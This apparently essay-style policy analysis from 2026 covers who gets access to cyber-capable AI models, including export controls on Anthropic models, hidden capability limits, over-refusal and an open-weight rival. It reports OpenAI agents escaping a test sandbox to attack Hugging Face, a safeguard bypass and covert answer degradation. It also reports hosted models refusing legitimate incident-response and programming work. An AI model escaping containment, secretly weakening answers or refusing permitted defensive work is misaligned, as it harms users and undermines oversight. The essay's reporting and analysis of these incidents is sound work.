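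Governments have also influenced who gets access, and have not always widened it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company did not give the model to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations received it.

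Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico quoted a senior US official explaining that "they're American companies", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

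The request is understandable if officials wanted to know first what a model could do to American networks. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had confirmed what Mythos Preview could do. Without such testers, people outside the United States must trust either a company that sells the model or a government that may want to use it. The White House also seems to have acted without a law or published rule, so nobody could appeal.

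A similar problem arose in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled goods. Happe and colleagues write that this hindered researchers from reporting flaws across borders. After protests from researchers and software companies, the United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. Much the same software runs in every country, so a flaw that a foreign researcher can't investigate or report may well exist in American systems.

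Others have proposed taking the decision away from developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would assign every system to one of three tiers according to four things: what it can do, how independently it acts, how serious its field of use is, and its intended purpose and safety record. The highest tier that any of these points to would apply, so a company couldn't avoid controls by calling a dangerous model educational. The proposal considers three candidates for the job of assigning tiers:

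- Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their judgement.
- Regulators have the authority, but legal thresholds are slow to change and crude.
- Independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, can examine each system. The paper prefers this option.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. But an independent evaluator needs access to the model, and the British institute depends on companies choosing to provide it. If such institutes ran a tier system, they would need a legal right to test models, and their governments would probably need to agree on whose institute goes first. Approval would also have to be quick, because a defender who waits four months for it may have lost most of the head start.

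### GPT-6.2 Astra and the abilities now at stake

By December 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed Anthropic in April, was well behind the best models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

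Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model some help. A company with alert staff would be harder to attack, and a member of the public would first have to get past the safeguards. But an attacker could afford many failed attempts at about $50 each.

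Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The advice is sensible whatever one thinks of restricting models. Reassessing resilience involves more than repairing known flaws, because an intruder that finds its own route through a network can also exploit weak passwords and insecure settings.

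OpenAI limits access to these abilities much as Anthropic does. In September it announced that the most advanced abilities of GPT-6 Astra would not be available to the public, and two days later it released the model without them, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Security specialists can apply for more access through Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

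These arrangements mean that a stranger can't simply ask GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company. How long this helps depends on when someone releases a comparable open-weight model. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap at four months in 2026. The institute cautions that the narrower gap may not hold after jumps as large as this spring's. If it did hold, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra from about January 2027.

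## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two models

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners for three days before a US government order ended the arrangement. The government had controlled exports of AI chips for years, but had never used export law to decide who could use a particular model. LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press. It cut off a service people were already using, so some of the harm is easier to see than if the models had never been released.

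### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That week, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

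Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side says a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

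The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The government seems to have intended the shutdown. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick that night, having realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

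Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the company's first changes. Access then returned in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Approved partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
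| 26 to 30 June | None | Over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | General public | The same American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

### When access counts as an export

Export law mostly concerns things that cross a border, but American rules also cover "deemed exports." If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a restricted chip design to a colleague from India is treated as having exported it to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners under these rules.

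Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a general rule requires. The government had already used these letters to block sales of AI chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreign nationals worldwide.

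The government's case was weakest on whether using a model amounts to receiving technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but not the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on another company's server was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

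The government could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the rule on deemed exports excludes a program's machine-readable version even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal basis plausible and thought the weights were the clearest example of controlled technology. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. He warned that this could backfire by shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign employees had no exemption until 26 June, and it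 isn't known whether their absence delayed the repair.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later.

### The executive order signed ten days earlier

On 2 June President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the government and the developer would choose together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according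 to BGR Group (2026).

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the executive order as explicitly barring mandatory licensing. The order says only that nothing in its section on reviewing models authorises a licensing requirement, which left the Commerce Department free to look for authority in older export laws. The two policies still conflicted. The executive order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, the government cut off everyone's access to two of the most capable models.

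The review didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Fable 5, since officials had until August to design it. But American and British government testers had tried to break the model's safeguards before the launch.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the ban. David Sacks publicly gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, that this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not surpassed Mythos's level.

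Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard. In their tests, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest models.

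If those results are right, the marginal risk from what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero, because a Chinese intelligence service could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. Other security experts made Anthropic's point about competing models in an open letter.

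Officials could still have been right to worry, because someone who gets past a safeguard to do something harmless may be able to adapt the method to something dangerous. Fable 5 also had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic answered that its filter deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that Amazon's method had unblocked only requests within that margin. The government has not published an example of someone using the method to get help that weaker models couldn't give, which would be the best evidence against Anthropic.

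Officials also had reasons for distrust unrelated to Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more after officials approved the list. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A group linked to China had also reportedly got into Mythos. That would have been a better reason for the order than Amazon's finding, but Tech Policy Press notes that the report rested on a single source.

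### The terms on which the models returned

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

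Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter probably did little for security, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

The agreement on testing may turn out to be worth more. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways round safeguards. The draft scale has four criteria:

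- how much the method adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the method into an attack
- how easily someone could discover it

The first criterion is marginal risk, and Amazon's finding would apparently have scored very low on it. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government might have had a more useful argument on 12 June, about the finding's score rather than about whether the company was taking the matter seriously.

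These commitments were only partly voluntary, since the government could switch the models off again. Fortune (2026) called the result "essentially a licensing regime" that officials denied was one, with rules they seemed to make up as they went along. The licences proposed in 2023 would at least have come with published standards. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it asked for this to happen through a transparent process set out in law.

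An informal system also lets rivals get a company's product withdrawn with a few phone calls. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted a withdrawal, and as a large shareholder it stood to lose from one.

### Lost time and a rule that was easy to evade

Businesses that had built the two models into their daily operations had work stop mid-task. Most could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor, since the order covered no other models, but security teams found Mythos 5 harder to replace. Approved American organisations lost two weeks, about 4% to 8% of the 6-to-12-month head start that Anthropic expected. Foreign partners lost more. The effect on software security may have been smaller than the lost time suggests, because maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could fix.

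The ban on foreigners would probably have achieved little even if Anthropic had been able to apply it only to them. Anthropic was already blocking access from hostile countries. R Street Institute points out that users can disguise their location, and that the order did not stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. A foreign intelligence service could easily have used these workarounds, while a Canadian programmer who obeyed the rules would have lost access.

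### Whether foreign customers moved away

The order alarmed American allies. French and Dutch politicians from rival parties called for Europe to control its own AI. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected the idea that Washington had deliberately used a "kill switch" against its allies. He wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the government might have had a real security concern or might have overreacted. He is probably right about the motive, but it made no difference to a European company that lost the model in the middle of a job.

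CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. This is plausible, but there is little hard evidence that many customers have moved. Cancelled contracts, a fall in Anthropic's foreign sales, or new public spending that officials attributed to the order would be more convincing than statements made in the first few weeks.

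The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic's huge share sale that autumn suggests that investors didn't expect customers to leave en masse. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued during the ban that other models were good enough for most European uses, which gave customers less reason to change their plans. Even a clear rise in the use of Chinese models would be hard to attribute to the order, because customers might have chosen Kimi K3 anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot announced that model on 16 July, and it beat every earlier open-weight model on a test of writing exploits.

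For governments that want to replace American models, cost and access to computing power are bigger obstacles than lack of motivation. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could afford to train a leading model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to train one in three years. The United States and China also control most of the computing power.

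Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper forms of independence, such as running open-weight models on domestic computers, sharing facilities with neighbouring countries, and negotiating guarantees of access. Open weights are only a partial solution, because the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models.

Their best historical comparison is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000. It could still deny the service in a crisis after that, and Europe went on to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo took many years and a lot of public money, so the lack of visible results after a few months is weak evidence about whether the June order will have a similar effect.

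### Suddenness, secrecy and the power to withdraw

The order was meant to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from foreign adversaries. It backfired in the strict sense only if those adversaries ended up with greater hacking abilities, and there is no evidence of that so far. This would most likely happen slowly. Foreign customers would move to Chinese models, their money and attention would help Chinese developers improve those models, and anyone could then download the improved versions. Most of these customers would be harmless, so the danger would come from the better models.

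The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month because of similar worries. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the process wasn't quite optimal. But nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet, so no customer's work stopped, and the delay caused much less alarm. Much of the extra damage in Anthropic's case came from withdrawing a model after its release, with a few hours' warning and no public explanation.

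A clear law with published tests and a right of appeal would have avoided most of that damage. It would have done less to reassure foreign governments, because Washington could still cut them off. These safeguards would make a cutoff less likely to be arbitrary, but a country that depends on the model for its defence may still want an alternative.

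## Researchers and defenders refused by closed models

Government orders like the one in June are rare, and people doing legitimate work run into a developer's own filters much more often. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer takes an action such as saving a change). The question set off the tool's restrictions on hacking, and the error message offered a form for requesting an exemption.

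A mistaken refusal like this wastes a few minutes, but refusals do much more harm when they cover someone's whole field of research or come while an intruder is inside a company's servers.

### Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's help with hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. The limit on frontier model development covered tasks such as building pre-training software, coordinating a training run across many chips, and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected this limit not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

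When a user asked Fable 5 about hacking, they saw a notice that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 was answering instead. When a user asked for help with training a frontier model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and showed no notice. Willison (2026) quotes the original policy, under which these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also quotes the methods, which included altering the prompt and using steering vectors to change the network's internal activity as it produces an answer. Anthropic had disclosed all this, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

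The backlash began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies were using safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, requests that triggered the filter went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programmers using Anthropic's interface got a reason for any refusal.

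Anthropic said it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard to find a way around it, according to the explanation Willison reproduces. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which takes longer to build. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and interrupt fewer harmless requests. That is a real advantage, but hiding the limit could also ruin research. If a team asks Fable 5 to speed up its training software and the suggestions don't work, the team can't tell whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the answer. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert wrote that he lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over a restriction, since he can easily test for a visible limit and work around it.

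*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This could be a large part of those organisations' work. If they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened roughly 30% of the answers they received, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

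### Safety and competition as reasons for the limit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the limit. The company worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own, perhaps without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

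That rule protects Anthropic's business. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, accuse the company of flexing "its monopolistic muscle". Mowshowitz suspects a mix of two motives and considers both legitimate, but he thought hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

Anthropic's filter screened requests by subject, so it treated a cautious university group and a reckless start-up alike. This design does not perfectly fit either motive, because a company worried only about careless developers would exempt careful ones, and a company worried only about competitors would exempt universities.

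Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while stopping others from using it for theirs. He expected this to advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', but this is very close to the attitude LeCun complained about in 2023.

The limit probably did little to slow the largest developers, such as OpenAI and Google, which have strong models of their own and don't need Fable 5. It most slowed people without a frontier model, including academics, though they could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The limit would have backfired if it had helped careless developers catch up, for instance by pushing talented researchers to improve open models that those developers then used, but nobody has shown that this happened.

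### Biologists and the 16-hour exercise

Biologists lost more from these refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, using Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one.

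The test shows how much time the model could save a plant scientist. It also shows why Anthropic was nervous, since someone designing a crop disease might save just as much. In August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). But it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

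### The Hugging Face defenders

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and got into part of its systems.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then wanted AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, to work out which passwords and keys it had touched and which actions were decoys. This meant giving the model real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading hosted models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work", according to the later technical report quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

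The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own machines, so they didn't have to send the exposed passwords and keys to another company. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face complained that the hosted models' filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Both may submit exactly the same text, so a better filter might not solve this, and the developer needs to know who is asking. For example, someone who pastes in a list of failed break-in attempts might want to repair the server or to make the next attempt succeed.

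The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. It also said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### How much one incident supports Andrew Ng

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026), who had opposed SB 1047, called the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier and thus increase safety. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts, but would emphasise responsible use more than making the model itself safe.

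The incident is good evidence that open models can make defence easier. The closed models' filters hindered a legitimate defender during an emergency, and an open model did the work instead. The incident is also the best example so far of the problem for defenders that Howard predicted in 2023.

The July incident is much weaker evidence about whether open models increase safety overall, because that also depends on what attackers do with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 100 serious attempts a month and 20 succeed. An open model helps defenders cut the success rate to 15%, but it also lets more people attack, so attempts double to 200 and 30 succeed. If attempts rose only to 120, 18 would succeed and Ng would be right. The incident can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased prototype.

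GLM-5.2 also played a narrower part in the defence than some accounts suggest. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through warnings, had already detected the break-in, and GLM-5.2 helped the staff understand what the intruder had done. The filters hindered the defence, but there is no sign that the refusals let the intruder do more damage, so the filters did not backfire in the strict sense. That was partly luck, since Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 less than a month before the attack.

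Hugging Face has an interest in keeping models open because its business relies on them. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken out against restricting open models. This is a reason to discount his general conclusions, but less of a reason to doubt the company's specific account of what the filters blocked.

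David Sacks concluded instead that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. This argument from marginal risk works fairly well for Opus 4.8, which reportedly performed about as well as GLM-5.2. It works less well for Fable 5, which had stronger hacking abilities behind its filters. A company could follow Sacks's advice by letting its models analyse logs, and still have them refuse to write new attacks.

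Most small organisations couldn't have copied Hugging Face's solution at short notice. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights need about 372 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines would be enough. Many companies could afford those, but they would have to buy them and learn to use them before an attack.

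### What academic access programmes promise

Developers and public bodies also offer researchers free or discounted access. In *After the Award* (2026), Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined what happens between winning such access and being allowed to use it. She collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026. She excluded three because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages didn't specifically mention AI. Of the remaining ten, six were run by AI companies.

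Two separate AI-assisted passes then classified each programme's terms, using the same written rules and without seeing each other's results.

| Finding, out of ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 | 9 |
| Accepts only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
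| Doesn't state who is liable | 5 | 7 |
| Doesn't clearly let the winner start without further approval from their institution | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for getting into the programmes but found only three. The rules on who could apply were usually clear, but what happened afterwards was much less clear.

The last row may look worse than it is because it combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Only one programme had a definite obstacle, and only in the first pass. The two passes put five of the ten programmes in the same category on this question, compared with about three expected by chance. The figures for eligibility and duration are much more reliable.

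Lavinda also reports her own case at a US university, which required staff to contact its IT department before getting any AI product, even a free one. She had a 25-seat workspace for her team and asked whether she could use it with public data. She got an automatic ticket and, 18 days later, still had no substantive reply. She acknowledges that one case can't show how common the problem is.

The delay came from the university, so the study is weak evidence against closed models in particular. A university that reviews free AI products might well insist on reviewing a downloaded model too. The study also doesn't measure how many researchers AI companies turn away. It does show that a company can count 25 seats as awarded while nobody has permission to use them for the planned research.

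### Verified access for defenders and researchers

One remedy is to check who people are and loosen the filters for those who pass. Anthropic already had a verification programme for security work in April, when its filter stopped Helton. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes the current version. Its Defense Access level covers responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, the work Hugging Face needed to do. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply as individuals.

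Defenders who pass a check don't necessarily get much more help from a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced security requests, such as getting round a login, and the version for defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue answered 2%. The less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. These requests involved attack techniques, so the defenders' version may be more helpful with defensive tasks such as analysing a log.

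The developer's main cost is staff to check applicants and watch for stolen accounts. Users have to apply before an emergency and put up with extra security. OpenAI has required physical security keys for all Daybreak accounts since September, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Consultancies such as Accenture can build the models into their services, but their clients don't automatically get direct access. A small hospital could benefit by hiring one of these firms, if it can afford to.

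Verified access would still exclude people who can't prove their identity or purpose, people in countries the developer doesn't serve, and anyone who hadn't applied before an attack. It also wouldn't help an organisation that can't send its data to an outside company.

For AI research, Lambert proposes giving academics and people at non-profits access without the safeguards. This would cost Anthropic little compared with training a model. But it wouldn't remove Anthropic's stated worry, because academics publish their methods and careless developers can read them. It would also leave out start-ups and independent programmers, some of whom do useful research.

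In biology, Anthropic's verification lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work, according to Lavinda's data. Developing a drug takes much longer, so a company would have to keep renewing its access and could lose it halfway through a project. Lavinda suggests inexpensive changes. Programmes would record how many winners start using their access and how long it takes them, and universities would publish who decides on requests and when to expect an answer.

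### Konwinski's research commons

All these schemes leave the developer in charge. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to that in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He is less troubled by Anthropic's decision to set a hidden limit than by its assumption that the decision was its to make. He wants a research commons where scientists from many institutions could do frontier research without joining a private company.

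The commons would need an enormous amount of computing power, access to the best models, and talented staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski gives no budget, but he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook. DeepSeek's work with limited chips gives this hope some support, although DeepSeek continued to complain about the shortage.

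Konwinski takes as his model the early internet, which people could build on without asking permission. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that two research groups can't use the same chips at the same time. Once Vint Cerf and others had designed the internet's protocols, a university could adopt them without using up anything another university needed.

A commons would therefore have to turn people away too. If 1,000 groups applied and it had enough chips for 50, the committee choosing among them might favour well-known universities or, if a government was paying, that country's citizens. A committee answerable to scientists and the public might still choose more fairly than a company that sells the model. But the commons couldn't help a defender in the middle of an attack unless it had already trained a suitable model and made it available. Konwinski says he doesn't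 want openness whatever the consequences, so if that model were also good at breaking into computers, the commons would need its own rules about who could have it.

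## GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability

Hugging Face's staff could analyse the July break-in with GLM-5.2 because the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download that model. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, and said it was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners, but Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks later.

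### Two weeks of controlled access

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it more post-training on longer and more varied tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that in some of this training, the model practiced finding flaws in controlled environments. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for security work, so GLM-5.3's hacking ability resulted more directly from a decision by its developer than Mythos Preview's did.

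During the delay, Z.ai tested the model, worked on its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

Z.ai responded directly to the complaint that Project Glasswing left small defenders out. It argued that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

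Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or altered the model after publishing the weights. It had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but only the trained refusals come with the download.

The two-week delay was long enough to test the model but not to repair much software. Maintainers of open-source projects were fixing about 23 flaws a week from those Anthropic had reported, so they would have fixed fewer than 50 in that time.

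The release date also shows how much time Anthropic's own restriction gave defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 129 days later. If it published the weights on schedule, on 28 August, defenders had a head start of 143 days (4.7 months). In June Anthropic had expected many developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai took less than three. As the unilateralist's curse would predict, Anthropic's restraint was effective only until another capable developer decided to release a similar model.

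### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. One of these, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can write programs that exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In earlier results that Anthropic described, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model produced two, with the help of proprietary tools, and the rest produced none.

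Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the September figures. The table also includes Z.ai's own results, which compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6% |
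| Average ExploitBench score, with credit for partial progress | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Finding and confirming flaws on CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

The difference in the first row is 12.2% against 13.7%, or about 1.5 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, suppose both models really succeed at the same rate, *p*. The best estimate of *p* is the combined rate, 106 successes in 820 attempts, or 12.9%. The typical size of a chance difference between two sets of 410 attempts is then

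standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

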